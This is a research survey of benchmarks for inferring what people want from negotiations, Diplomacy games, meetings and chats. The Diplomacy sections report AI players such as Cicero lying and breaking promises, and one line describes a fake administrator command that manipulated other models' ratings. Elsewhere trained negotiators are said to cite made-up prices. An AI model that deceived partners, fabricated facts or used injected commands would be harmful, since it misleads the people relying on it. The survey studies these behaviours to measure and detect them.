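3. Work out how likely each signal and each offer would be under every hypothesis. If $w_x$ is the weight of issue $x$ under $h$, the probability that the party voices a preference for that issue is $w_x / \sum_m w_m$. For offers, the method assumes that parties start with high demands and gradually lower them, so a hypothesis gains support when the party's offers would follow that course.
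4. Combine the evidence. With $d$ for the offer and $z$ for the signal, $P(h \mid d, z) \propto P(d \mid h)\,P(z \mid h)\,P(h)$.

If a party says that compensation is important, a hypothesis that puts half the weight on compensation becomes five times as likely relative to one that puts a tenth of the weight there. The last step treats words and offers as separate evidence, but people usually talk about the offer they are making, so the method probably counts some evidence twice. The instructions in step 2 require at least one signal for every party and allow GPT-4.1 to infer signals from the rules when a party hasn't mentioned something, so the method can't record that a quiet party gave no evidence.

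Konishi and colleagues measured the squared difference between the estimated and true points for each option. Lower is better.

| Method | Mayor | Other Cities | Union | Tourism | Environmental League | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words and offers | 159 | 217 | 120 | 99 | 201 | 159 |
| Offers only | 112 | 232 | 155 | 120 | 324 | 189 |
| GPT-4.1 guesses the points directly | 167 | 238 | 185 | 96 | 129 | 163 |

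An average of 159 corresponds to a typical error of about 13 points per option, which is large when most options are worth less than 20. If every option is counted equally, guessing 10 points for every option and every party would score about 189 on these payoffs, the same as the method that used only offers. Using the words as well as the offers reduced the error by 16 per cent, so the talk did contain information, but the estimates were still rough.

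The per-party figures are more useful than the average. Direct guessing was nearly as accurate overall as the full method, but it was much better for the Environmental League and much worse for the Union. The League's name and the description of its concerns may have helped GPT-4.1 guess its stakes. For the Mayor, whose title doesn't suggest any particular concerns, using the words made the estimate less accurate than using offers alone.

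### Knowing a preference and using it

Konishi and colleagues also ran each method 500 times and recorded how often the final deal satisfied all six parties. This happened in 62 per cent of runs when every party used the full method, 56 per cent with offers only, 37 per cent with no explicit estimates and 32 per cent with direct guesses. Ranking the methods by their deals gives a different order from ranking them by accuracy, because SportCo's direct guesses had a smaller error than its estimates from offers.

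In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) separated the two abilities by giving one side, in some runs, a ranked list of what the other side wanted. Two copies of Qwen3-235B bargained over a car and nine other terms, such as the warranty and the delivery date. Each player's result was scored on a scale where 0 is walking away and 1 is the player's ideal deal. Giving the seller the list raised the buyer's score by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. The seller's loss is small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that the list helped the seller.

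The informed models had the list of the other side's priorities, so their written reasoning usually described those priorities correctly. But sellers tended to offer things the buyers wanted without asking for anything in return. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone named than on how much either side cared about price. Requiring both sides to state before each offer what they would give and what they wanted back didn't make the deals more efficient, and it raised the share of failed talks between informed players from 13 to 20 per cent.

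Cui and Lin found a similar gap in the small model they trained to report its beliefs before acting. When they replaced its reported belief with the ordering farthest from the truth, its action changed on only 1.8 per cent of turns. A company that inspected this model's reported beliefs about its users would learn very little about why it made a particular offer.

Software can make a model act on inferences about its partner. In *BEDA*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on the correct answers to estimate what a partner wants or believes, then used its estimates to restrict which facts a larger model could mention. In a cooperative game in which two players look for a mutual friend, GPT-4 succeeded 82.5 per cent of the time under these restrictions, compared with 76 per cent when it simply received all the estimates and 75 per cent when it received random ones. The small model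 was about 90 per cent accurate on that game but 74 per cent on CaSiNo, where the partners are also rivals.

Payoff tables supply a correct answer for every conversation, so developers can use them to reward a model for correct inferences. They can also reward it for the points it wins and hope that it learns to infer people's stakes in the process. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, training a 4-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning with no direct reward for correct inferences.

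In a separate experiment, the model was trained to infer its partner's preferences, choose an action and predict the partner's reaction. Before training, asking the model to follow these steps lowered its average result from 0.454 to 0.353, even though it inferred preferences with about 62 per cent accuracy. Training it on worked examples from GPT-5.2 raised the result to 0.546, compared with 0.500 for training on actions alone. Among the trained versions, those that better predicted the partner's next move also got better deals, while accuracy in inferring preferences made little difference.

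In bargaining, then, predicting what someone will do next may matter more than knowing what they want. But readers of a meeting summary rely directly on its description of each person, so a system that writes summaries needs a direct test of how accurately it infers what each person wants.

### Limits of an assigned stake

CaSiNo has only six possible priority orderings, and the points for first, second and third place never change, so a reader who knows the rules never has to estimate how much each item matters. Every player can win at most 36 points in CaSiNo and 100 in Harborco, so neither game can test whether a system notices that one person has far more at stake than the others. An experimenter could fix this by multiplying Omar's whole column by four, including his payoff for no deal. His priorities and the deals worth accepting would stay the same, but he would have four times as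 much to gain or lose. A good reader might detect this from how hard he bargained, but his bargaining might not show it.

Players also have no history with their assigned stakes. Marta may not want to discuss a custody arrangement in front of colleagues, but a CaSiNo player has no reason to be embarrassed about needing firewood and may earn more by explaining why he needs it. Players' stakes are therefore probably easier to infer than those of people in a real meeting. Real stakes could also be easier to infer in some ways, since people who have cared about something for years may keep coming back to it without noticing.

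Payoff tables handle bluffing well. If Omar says the evening matters most to him, so that he can "give it up" later in return for keeping the drums, his column still shows that the evening is worth $1 to him. A survey or a human annotator might miss the bluff. But a game tests whether a system can see through bluffs only if some players bluff. Konishi and colleagues' method assumes that the parties are broadly truthful. A tester should compare the system's accuracy for players whose claims match their tables with its accuracy for players whose claims don't.

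Training may make AI negotiators' stakes harder to infer from their messages. In Hua and colleagues' price negotiations, the untrained buyer mentioned its private target price in 53 per cent of its messages. After training on examples, it did so in 1 per cent, and it often cited market prices, some of which it had made up. Transcripts from older models may therefore contain more information about stakes than transcripts from newer ones.

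When language models play the game, Smith's conditions don't clearly apply. The model receives a table but no money, so its "preference" is an instruction that it may or may not follow. In Carrasco Pollo and colleagues' runs, the older model Mixtral 8x7B proposed deals below its own minimum 24 per cent of the time, compared with 0.6 per cent for GPT-4o. Cosentino and colleagues' bargainers agreed on prices that were only weakly related to how much they were supposed to care about price. If a player ignores its table, a system that reads the player's behaviour correctly will be marked wrong against that table. Before using such transcripts, a tester should check that the players' choices follow their payoffs.

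### From pairs to groups

The CaSiNo results show that a short chat can contain enough evidence to identify someone's priorities far more often than chance. They are much weaker evidence of how well a system would read a group. Both campers have to agree before there is a deal, so both have to take part, and the 64 per cent figure depends on having five messages from the person in question. In a group, Omar might send only one. His "fine" might also answer either Ravi's proposal or Lena's, an ambiguity that can't arise between two people.

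A system is also less likely to get everyone right in a larger group. If it got each person's ordering right 64 per cent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get everyone right in about 26 per cent of groups of three and 7 per cent of groups of six.

Harborco has the right number of parties, but language models played all of them in the benchmark, in both replications, and in Konishi and colleagues' experiment. A stronger test would pay three or more people, give them neutral roles and unequal stakes, and let a majority decide, so that one player could lose a lot without having to speak.

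## Diplomacy games, where messages can be checked against moves

A payoff table shows what a player stood to gain, but not what that player planned to do. The board game Diplomacy leaves a good record of plans. Seven players each run a European power on the eve of the First World War, and before every turn they negotiate, mostly by private message. They then submit written orders that all take effect at the same time. A log of the game therefore contains what each player told the others and did next.

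The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. Each centre supports one army or fleet, and a player who controls 18 centres wins. A unit can stay put, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit, including another player's. The larger force wins a battle, the defender wins a tie, and there are no dice. Players therefore usually need someone else's support to advance, but the rules don't require anyone to keep a promise.

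### Reading intentions from orders

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu et al., 2024) gives an example in which England offers to support a German fleet into Sweden, and Germany agrees. The agreement shows only what Germany was willing to tell England. If the fleet then goes to Sweden, the order alone doesn't show whether Germany had meant to go there anyway. The board shows that the fleet could also have moved to the North Sea or attacked England in Norway. An order to attack Norway, after that agreement and with Sweden within reach, is strong evidence that Germany had turned against England by the time it submitted the order.

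Orders also show how players treat each other over several turns. Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015), in *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, used them to label relationships in 249 online games with 145,000 messages. They counted supporting another player's unit as friendly, and invading that player's territory or supporting that player's enemy as hostile. They left out moves by two players into the same empty province, because allies sometimes do this on purpose to keep it empty.

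They then looked for established friendships that ended in at least two hostile acts. Before these friendships ended, the eventual betrayers wrote more positively than players in comparable friendships that lasted. A reader who judges attitudes by tone would therefore tend to misread the players who were about to attack.

### Turning a message into a claim about a move

Wongkamjan and colleagues studied how well Cicero, a Diplomacy system that Meta introduced in 2022, communicates with people. To compare messages with orders, they first had annotators translate 8,878 utterances from earlier games into abstract meaning representation, a format that records who does what to whom. The annotators could see the sender, the recipient and the state of the game. About half of the utterances, such as "Lemme think about your idea", contained no claim about a move. Only 598 contained all the details,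 because players often leave out what the map makes obvious, such as which fleet they mean.

The researchers trained a parser on these annotations. When Germany agrees to England's proposal, the parser should produce "F SKA - SWE", meaning that the fleet in the Skagerrak moves to Sweden. A program then compares this move with Germany's order. The parser's output scored 66.6 out of 100 for overlap with the annotators' versions, up from 22.8 before the Diplomacy training.

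Let $a$ be the move in the message and $F_i$ the final orders of player $i$. If player $i$ promised the move, the commitment is broken when

$$a \notin F_i.$$

To detect persuasion, the program also needs $P_j$, the moves that player $j$ planned before anyone spoke. A suggestion to player $j$ counts as persuasive when

$$a \notin P_j \quad\text{and}\quad a \in F_j.$$

Human players typed in their plans before each round of negotiation, and the researchers took Cicero's from its internal records. If Germany had planned to enter the North Sea but went to Sweden instead, it counts as having been persuaded by England. The recorded plans serve much the same purpose as a private survey before a discussion.

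The team ran 24 games, which produced 27,665 messages. People filled 69 of the seats and Cicero filled the other 99. People marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and each message they received as true or a suspected lie.

The checks on these records gave mixed results. In a sample of 4,792 messages, the program flagged 39 as broken commitments. An expert reader agreed with 20 of those and found 8 that the program missed. Players and experts also disagreed about what counted as a lie. In 1,611 messages, players marked 75 as lies and experts marked 16, but both marked only 3 of the same messages. Raw agreement was 95 per cent, nearly all of it on messages that neither considered a lie. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, works out at about 0.05.

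Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. The program found broken commitments in 0.8 per cent of Cicero's messages to people, 1.2 per cent of people's messages to Cicero and 1.5 per cent of their messages to each other. But people suspected 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages, twice the rate for messages from other people. About half of the program's flags were wrong, so the small differences in broken commitments are uncertain. The persuasion measure was more reliable, as 81 per cent of its detections were correct. By that measure, people succeeded in 21 per cent of their attempts to persuade other people, and Cicero succeeded in 11 per cent.

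### Why a mismatch need not be a lie

In one of these games, Germany asked France to stay out of Burgundy. France agreed, marked the message as true, and then moved into Burgundy. France may have meant it and changed plans after hearing from someone else. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of cases in which AI systems deceived people, divides an honest commitment into two parts. A player has to mean it when making it and then carry it out. The survey found that Cicero had failed to do both, in different games.

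The order shows only whether the player carried out the promise. If players also label each message as honest or deceptive when they send it, a tester can tell a lie from a change of plan. The answer "keep Burgundy clear" could be right about what France intended when it replied, even though it was wrong about what France would do at the end of the turn.

Many lies in Diplomacy aren't about moves. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) used keywords to sort 842 lies from 12 games between people, and only 286 concerned moves. Others involved things like loyalty or made-up excuses, which are hard to check against an order.

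The same researchers built a lie detector that uses Cicero's estimates of how good each position is. It looks for proposals that would help the sender and hurt the recipient if the sender broke the deal. In 1,000 messages containing 80 lies, it flagged 20 messages, 19 of them lies. A small language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, flagged 45.5 per cent of the messages, and fewer than one in ten of those were lies. The model was given Cicero's predictions of each player's orders and often treated proposals that differed from them as deceptive. But a position usually allows several reasonable moves, so an unexpected proposal is weak evidence of a lie.

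### How players negotiate

In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) labelled the messages in 4,000 games between people for eight tactics, such as reasoning, apologising and building rapport. They used a small language model for the labelling, after comparing several such models with three experts on 128 messages from a separate set of games. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect. All eight tactics were positively correlated with gaining supply centres in the same year, and the correlation was strongest for discussing moves, at 0.24. This doesn't show that the tactics caused the gains, since players in a good position may have more to discuss.

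A tactic label describes how someone negotiates but may reveal little about what they want. For example, a player can reassure an ally just before attacking them. The study is more useful as a warning about transcripts in which language models play every side. The models it tested offered less reassurance and shared fewer personal thoughts than people did. They also wrote more assertively, while people often hedged or joked. Training the models on people's messages reduced these differences but didn't eliminate them. A system that infers plans well from models' messages may therefore do worse with messages from people.

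### Private diaries

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets ordinary language models play the full game. Each model keeps a private diary and rates every other power from −2 (enemy) to +2 (ally), updating the ratings after each round of negotiation.

A diary may give the reason for an order. If Italy's army stays in Venice, next to Austria, the order is the same whether Italy trusts Austria, fears an attack or is waiting for a second army. A diary can also record plans for later turns and attitudes towards powers that Italy's units can't yet reach.

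But the diary is also text from the same model and may not describe what determines the model's orders. The beliefs reported by Cui and Lin's small negotiator, for example, had almost no effect on its actions. Ratings can also change for reasons unrelated to the game. In one of Duffy and colleagues' experiments, Turkey tried to win over powers that all considered it an enemy. A fake administrator command in its messages shifted their ratings more than twice as far as the most successful ordinary persuasion method, although nothing on the board had changed.

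The software can replay a single turn dozens of times, so a tester could check Italy's rating of Austria by changing it from +2 to −2 and comparing the orders. The turn must give Italy a real choice between helping and harming Austria. If the orders stay the same, the rating is poor evidence of the attitude behind Italy's play.

Duffy and colleagues also compared the models' promises with their next orders, using GPT-4o to identify the promises and judge whether they were kept. The four models they tracked broke between 35 and 51 per cent of their promises. They broke 66 to 76 per cent of promises to support another unit, but only 10 to 30 per cent of promises to stay neutral. Duffy and colleagues suggest that models break the promises that would limit them most. Another explanation is that a model can stay neutral by doing nothing, whereas support requires a precise order. Between 6 and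 14 per cent of the models' orders were invalid, so some apparent betrayals may have been mistakes.

The judging adds more uncertainty. Three GPT-4o judges, differing only in a randomness setting, agreed on 84 per cent of 50 messages, with a kappa of 0.5. Because the judges were all the same model, this agreement measures only GPT-4o's consistency, and they could all be making the same mistakes.

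### Scoring a reader against the board

A reader can predict many orders without seeing any messages. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a version of Diplomacy in which players cannot talk and have to infer each other's intentions from moves on the board. A test of how well a system understands the negotiation therefore needs a *board-only baseline*, a reader that sees the position and past orders but no messages.

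The tester would stop the log just before the players see each other's orders. One copy of the system would get the board, past orders and every message, and another would get only the board and past orders. Both would make three kinds of prediction about each power.

| Prediction | Ground truth |
|---|---|
| The next order for each unit | The orders the player submits |
| Attitude to each neighbour, from −2 to +2 | The player's private rating, checked against support and attacks over the next two seasons |
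| Ranking of five territories by importance | The player's private ranking, made just before submitting orders |

For orders, the main result is the gain from reading the messages. If $A_i$ is the share of power $i$'s orders that the system predicts correctly,

$$G_i = A_i(\text{board and messages}) - A_i(\text{board only}).$$

If the system gets four of Germany's six orders right with the messages and three without them, the gain is about 17 percentage points. The overall result averages the seven powers' gains, weighting each power equally.

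Each pair of players needs two attitude scores, one in each direction, since Italy may rate Austria +2 while Austria prepares to invade Italy. Players also need to rank territories privately, because their orders show priorities only when they could have tried for either of two places. If a player's fleet enters Sweden because another unit is blocking Denmark, the move doesn't show which of the two the player values more.

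In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models one player's view of a Diplomacy game and asked them to predict the other players' orders. Adding the messages that this player had sent or received raised GPT-6-Sol's accuracy from 31.8 to 32.9 per cent, and that of a small model trained on such games from 47.0 to 47.9 per cent.

They also tested messages with the text blanked out. GPT-6-Sol predicted the whole next board correctly 8.9 per cent of the time without messages, 11.1 per cent with them and 10.2 per cent with blank ones. Blank messages therefore produced more than half of the small gain, so the test should include this control.

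These results don't show that the messages contain little information. Forty-four per cent of the samples had no messages, and GPT-6-Sol ran at a low reasoning setting. The models also never saw the conversations between other players. A reader with the full log could notice that Austria had promised the same province to both Italy and Russia.

The baseline should also be good at the game. In games without messages, GPT-6-Sol predicted 20.7 per cent of the other players' individual orders, slightly worse than always guessing each unit's most common order (22.6 per cent). DipNet, a program trained to imitate human players, predicted 45.9 per cent from the board. A system that reads messages but scores below DipNet may have learned something from the negotiation, but DipNet is still better at predicting the next move.

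Messages should help most when negotiation changes a player's mind. The tester can find these cases by comparing players' final orders with the plans they recorded before talking, then report the gain from messages in these cases separately.

### One goal and many private conversations

Everyone in Diplomacy wants supply centres, so a reader knows each player's basic goal before the game starts. Players differ in which centres they want and whom they will work with to get them, but much of that follows from the map. Germany's interest in Denmark, for example, can be inferred from its position, whereas nothing about Marta's job at the dental practice would reveal her custody arrangement. A system could therefore predict alliances and attacks very well and still be unable to discover that two people in a meeting want different things for different reasons.

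Diplomacy conversations also differ from meetings. As Niculae and colleagues note, most are between two players, and seven players can form 21 pairs. A reader of the full log has to combine what Austria told Italy with what it told Russia, but rarely has to work out who a "fine" was addressed to, or what someone thinks when they sit through a discussion without objecting. A tester could make every message public to bring the game closer to a meeting. Players who said nothing would still have to submit orders, so the log would contain ground truth about them too.

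## Meetings and chats labelled by human readers

Participants in an ordinary meeting don't submit orders and usually don't fill in private forms, but a tester who has only the transcript can still ask readers to label what each participant wanted. Sapkota and colleagues point out that tests of theory of mind in multi-party conversation have relied on synthetic data, so labelled transcripts of real people are useful despite their limits.

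Careful annotators can usually work out who made a proposal, who supported it or objected, and what reasons they gave. At the dental practice, they would record that Tom and Priya wanted Friday and that Marta accepted it with a reservation. They might guess that she was reluctant, but they could not know about the custody arrangement, because she never mentioned it. Silent participants are even harder to interpret, since they may agree, not care, or have decided that objecting wasn't worth the trouble.

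### The AMI and ICSI meetings

The AMI and ICSI corpora, both recorded in English in the 2000s, are two of the most widely used collections of annotated meetings. AMI contains about 100 hours of meetings. In roughly two-thirds of it, groups of four played a company team designing a remote control over a day. The organisers assigned them the roles of project manager, marketing expert, user interface designer and industrial designer. The rest are real meetings that would have taken place without the recording project.

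The roles gave people something to argue for but little to lose. For example, someone playing the industrial designer could lose the argument about batteries and be no worse off.

The ICSI corpus, named after the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, has 75 meetings and about 72 hours of speech. Its 53 speakers, about six to a meeting, were mostly researchers discussing their own projects, and nobody assigned them roles. Their stakes were real, since a student could leave a meeting with weeks of extra work, but the corpus has no private record of what each speaker had at stake.

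In both corpora, annotators labelled what each utterance did in the conversation. AMI's labels include suggestions and assessments, and annotators also marked some responses as supporting or opposing an earlier remark. ICSI's include suggestions, acceptances and rejections. A tester can use these labels to check whether a system correctly identifies who proposed an idea and who opposed it, but not how much the outcome mattered to anyone. Both corpora also label *backchannels* separately. These are responses such as "mm-hm" that show someone is listening, and a system that counts them as consent will overestimate how many people support an idea.

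AMI's design teams also rated their satisfaction after meetings, and in 2018 Catherine Lai and Gabriel Murray used those ratings to test software that predicts a group's satisfaction. The ratings are closer to a private record, but someone can be satisfied with how a meeting went and still dislike the decision. Both corpora have been public for so long that current models have probably been trained on them.

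### The restaurant chats

Lim and colleagues studied 47 LINE chats in which friends chose a restaurant. The choice had real consequences because the friends had to eat there, and the chats also have more detailed labels. The researchers had GPT-5 turn each chat into tables in four steps.

1. List the participants, the restaurants and the final choice. Then rate how strongly each person pushed suggestions and how readily they went along with other people's.
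2. Identify who first mentioned each restaurant, even when people later called it something else.
3. Label each person's final view of each restaurant as positive, negative, neutral or mixed.
4. Give the reasons for that view, using seven categories such as food quality, location, price and whether the whole group could accept the place.

They scored the tables against the experts' labels using $F_1$ and repeated the test with the older GPT-4o.

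| What the model extracted | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Restaurants discussed | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Restaurant chosen | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Who first mentioned each restaurant | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| How strongly each person pushed suggestions | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| How readily each person went along with others | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Each person's view of each restaurant | 0.73 | 0.82 |
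| Reasons for that view | 0.37 | 0.38 |

GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4o at tracking who mentioned what, but hardly better at identifying people's reasons. GPT-5's scores for identifying reasons stayed between 0.37 and 0.40 across four different prompts.

The 0.82 for people's views probably makes that task look easier than it is. The chats averaged between six and seven restaurants each, so many pairs of a person and a restaurant presumably involved no comment, and "neutral" is an easy answer for those. When scoring reasons, Lim and colleagues guarded against this problem by counting only the pairs for which the experts had found at least one reason. They also ran each prompt five times and passed the most accurate run on to the next step. A user with no answer key couldn't pick out the best run, so more errors would carry over.

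GPT-5's mistakes about the final choice mostly came from the way people talk. In 24 of the 47 groups, people referred to the chosen restaurant by its type of food, such as "Italian", which gave the model more trouble when the group had discussed two Italian restaurants. In two other chats, an interruption or a late link to a different restaurant misled the model.

GPT-5 overrated how readily people went along with others, and it also judged the friends to be keener than the experts did. In the five groups with the lowest scores on each task, it classed 46 per cent of weak suggestions as moderate, 14 per cent of neutral views as positive and 8 per cent of negative views as neutral.

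The model identified scheduling reasons 71 per cent of the time and price reasons 55 per cent, but only 37 per cent of the time did it recognise that someone favoured a restaurant because the whole group could accept it. This last reason matters most for inferring stakes because it separates people who like an option from people who are only accepting it. In the researchers' illustrative chat, A argues repeatedly for McDonald's, the other two prefer a restaurant called Miyamoto, and A then writes "Alright. Let's go then." A planner who takes this to mean that A likes Miyamoto may well book it again.

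Whether GPT-5's score of 0.38 for reasons is bad depends on how often two experts would choose the same reasons. If they would often differ, GPT-5 may be reading the chats about as well as another expert would. *Can Large Language Models Understand Dynamic Joint Decision-Making Processes?* describes a pilot with GPT-4o in which researchers who knew the social world of Japanese and Korean students made the labels themselves. That knowledge should help them notice a polite refusal.

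### NegotiationToM

*NegotiationToM* (Chan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tracks people's apparent preferences throughout a conversation, whereas the experts labelled each person's final view in the restaurant chats. The researchers had five graduate students read each of 395 CaSiNo camping negotiations one round at a time. After every round, the students recorded how each player seemed to rank food, water and firewood (the player's *desire*) and how each player seemed to think the other ranked them (the *belief*). They wrote "not given" if the chat hadn't yet shown a preference. For *intentions*, such as building rapport or finding out what the other player needs, the researchers converted CaSiNo's existing strategy labels.

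The desire labels can differ from the priorities that CaSiNo's experimenters assigned. In one chat, a player writes in the third round, "I really need food too", and adds that water doesn't matter much. The label is food, firewood, water. In the next round, the player asks for three packages of firewood and one each of food and water, and the label becomes firewood, food, water. The player's assigned ranking never changed, so at least one of these labels doesn't match it. A model that worked out the assigned ranking early and gave it in both rounds would lose points.

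The students agreed well with each other (kappa 0.79 overall). They agreed most on the top item (0.83 for desires and 0.85 for beliefs) and least on the middle one (0.72 and 0.74).

The models that Chan and colleagues tested are now old. The best result for desires and beliefs came from a 2023 version of GPT-4 that reasoned step by step. The human figures come from the majority vote of three other graduate students.

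| Measure | Best 2023 model | Human readers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole ranking right, desires | 63% | 91% |
| Whole ranking right, beliefs | 58% | 91% |
| Intentions ($F_1$, out of 100) | 40 | 84 |
| Desires right in every round of a chat | 18% | 75% |

A common mistake was to name an item when the right answer was "not given", in effect inventing a preference. Accuracy also depended heavily on how the question was asked. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 got 63 per cent of desires right when one prompt asked for the high, medium and low items together, 40 per cent when asked three separate questions, and 20 per cent when asked for a ranked list.

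Later scores are only slightly higher. On a sample of the same chats in English, *XToM* (2025) reports that Qwen3-235B scored 67 per cent on desires and 63 per cent on beliefs. DeepSeek R1 scored about the same, and GPT-4o scored 56 and 52 per cent. In *CoSToM*, Li, Shi and Deng (2026) used the full benchmark's labels to study two small open models, which got between 38 and 45 per cent of desires right before extra training. In *Jev-ToM*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) compared 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on nine theory-of-mind benchmarks, but did not include NegotiationToM. None of these papers gives a NegotiationToM score for the strongest models of late 2026, so the gap between models and people may be much smaller now.

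### What agreement between annotators measures

*Cohen's kappa* measures how far two annotators agree beyond chance. If $p_o$ is the share of cases on which they agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Suppose two annotators label 100 quiet participants as either content or opposed. Each marks 10 people as opposed, and they agree about 94 of the 100. Chance would produce agreement on 82 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.67. *Fleiss's kappa*, which Chan and colleagues used, applies the same idea to more than two annotators.

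It is tempting to conclude that annotators who agree this often must usually be right. That would follow if their mistakes were independent. Two annotators who are each right with probability $q$ about a yes-or-no question would then agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2.$$

Both annotators read the same words, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If their mistakes were independent and they did better than chance, agreement of 94 per cent would mean that each was right about 97 per cent of the time.

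Suppose private forms show that 30 of the 100 people were opposed, including everyone whom either annotator marked. Each annotator found 10 of the 30, a dissent recall of 33 per cent, and was right about 80 people rather than 97. Both missed the same 17 people. An AI that copied the first annotator's labels would get a perfect score on this test while missing 20 of the 30. A better system that correctly marked some of the 17 as opposed would lose points for doing so.

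More annotators would not solve this problem, because a majority vote removes one person's slips but keeps the mistakes that everyone makes. The 91 per cent for human readers on NegotiationToM has the same weakness, because it measures how closely one group of graduate students agreed with another about the chats. When Chawla and colleagues compared their expert's answers with CaSiNo's assigned priorities, she scored 75 per cent, but she answered different questions, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. A tester could measure the students' accuracy by comparing their labels for the last round of each chat with the priorities the experimenters assigned.

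Mistakes in an answer key can also go unnoticed for a long time. Chung and colleagues removed 50 questions from BigToM, an established benchmark of short stories, because their stories left out an event that the official answers depended on.

A majority vote throws away the information in annotators' disagreements. If two of five readers think Marta's "okay, I think" hides an objection, the tester can record that 40 per cent and check whether the system is also unsure. That would reward a system for noticing the ambiguity, although it still wouldn't show what Marta wanted.

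### Participants as their own annotators

Marta knows best what she meant, so in a stronger design, the tester gives each participant a private copy of the transcript soon after the meeting. Next to each of their own remarks, and each proposal they did not respond to, participants note what they wanted at that moment, how much it mattered to them, and whether they think their colleagues could have inferred this.

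Marta's last answer helps the tester tell whether the note-taker misread the transcript or the transcript lacked the information. If she writes that she kept her objection to herself, the note-taker had little chance of finding it. If she thinks she made it obvious, the tester can look for the hint that the note-taker missed. But people tend to overestimate how visible their feelings are, so the tester should also check whether outside readers can see the hint.

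A cheaper version asks participants to review the AI's inferences and mark each one right or wrong. Busy people may approve anything that sounds reasonable. The tester can measure this by mixing in some invented inferences. Suppose participants accept 80 per cent of the AI's inferences and 30 per cent of the invented ones. If they always accept a correct inference, and accept the AI's mistakes as often as the invented ones, the share that is really correct is

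$$\frac{0.80 - 0.30}{1 - 0.30} \approx 0.71.$$

The calculation has the same form as Cohen's kappa, with careless approval in place of chance agreement. Even 71 per cent may be too high, because an AI's mistakes are usually more plausible than statements made up by a tester.

Hindsight also distorts participants' labels. In a 1975 study by Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth, people estimated the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. When they later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to remember giving higher figures than they had for events they believed had happened. Similarly, Marta may remember having been only slightly worried about Fridays if her son's father agrees to swap days. The tester can reduce this effect by collecting labels on the same day, before anyone acts on the decision.

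Embarrassment is harder to deal with. Marta can't correct the statement that she is happy with the change without admitting that she misled her colleagues, so she may let it stand. She may also reject an accurate inference, such as "Marta has a serious family reason to object", because she doesn't want it on file. In that case, the system loses a point for being right, and it is no longer true that people always accept correct inferences, as the method assumes.

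The review can also do harm if Priya sees the inference about Marta and learns what Marta chose to keep private. Each participant should therefore review only the inferences about herself. For some groups, the tester can also collect a private rating from each participant before the meeting. If Marta rated the move at −9 the day before and now writes that she never minded, the tester knows to ask what changed before marking the AI wrong.

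## Simulated groups of language models with known preferences

The tester writes a preference profile for each participant, and language models play the participants in a conversation. The system under test reads the transcript and infers what each participant wants, with the profiles serving as ground truth. Because the participants are invented, the tester doesn't have to worry about their embarrassment or hindsight.

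To simulate the dental practice meeting, the tester would write three profiles and give each to a separate copy of a language model. In Marta's profile, the tester would assign the move to Friday a value of −9, give the custody arrangement as the reason, and instruct the model to speak briefly and keep the reason private unless someone asks. The three copies would then take turns adding messages to a shared chat.

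A profile can include a family, a reason and a way of speaking, which a payoff table leaves out. The tester can also change one feature at a time, such as the size of the group or how much its members' preferences clash. To vary openness, the tester could run the same meeting with Marta's persona stating her reason, hinting at it, or hiding her objection. If the AI being tested gets her right only when she states her reason, it is relying on what people say outright.

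### GroupTravelBench

Cheng and colleagues used this method for groups planning a holiday. Their benchmark has 650 tasks and 2,748 simulated travellers with preferences, in groups of two to six, such as couples, student roommates and three-generation families. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the travellers' preference tables from anonymised profiles of real people and lists of real attractions and fares. In one example, a boyfriend insists on flying, refuses to visit Lingshan Temple or eat Hunan food, and can spend at most 6,800 yuan. The average traveller has 23 preferences, most of them labelled "must", "prefer", "avoid" or "reject".

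The benchmark keeps three tables for each traveller. One holds the traveller's hidden original preferences, and another holds the agent's inferences. The third starts as a copy of the original preferences and changes when the traveller accepts a compromise. For example, if the agent asks the boyfriend to take the train and he agrees, his reply ends with a coded line. The software uses that line to update the third table, then deletes the line before the agent sees the message, so the agent has to notice the change from words such as "Sure, I can accept that".

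Each traveller opens with a message that reveals one to three preferences, then volunteers no others during the conversation. Travellers may also ask the agent for facts, such as the price of a ticket, which can hint at a preference.

The completeness score is the share of preferences in the third table that also appear in the agent's table. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 64 per cent and the other eight models scored between 18 and 31. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026. DeepSeek's score fell from 76 per cent in groups of two to 57 per cent in groups of six. The larger groups also tended to take longer trips to more cities, so group size may not be the only cause.

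The score pools the preferences of all the members of a group, so a traveller with 30 preferences counts three times as much as one with 10. It measures only recall, so inventing preferences doesn't lower an agent's score. It is also a weak measure of whether agents notice compromises, because these were rare. DeepSeek obtained the most, at 0.65 per task, while a group has about 97 preferences on average.

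For a test of inference, the main difficulty is that the score also depends on how well the agent asks questions. If a proportion $q$ of the preferences come up in the conversation, and the agent correctly records a proportion $r$ of those, then, ignoring lucky guesses,

$$\text{completeness} = q \times r.$$

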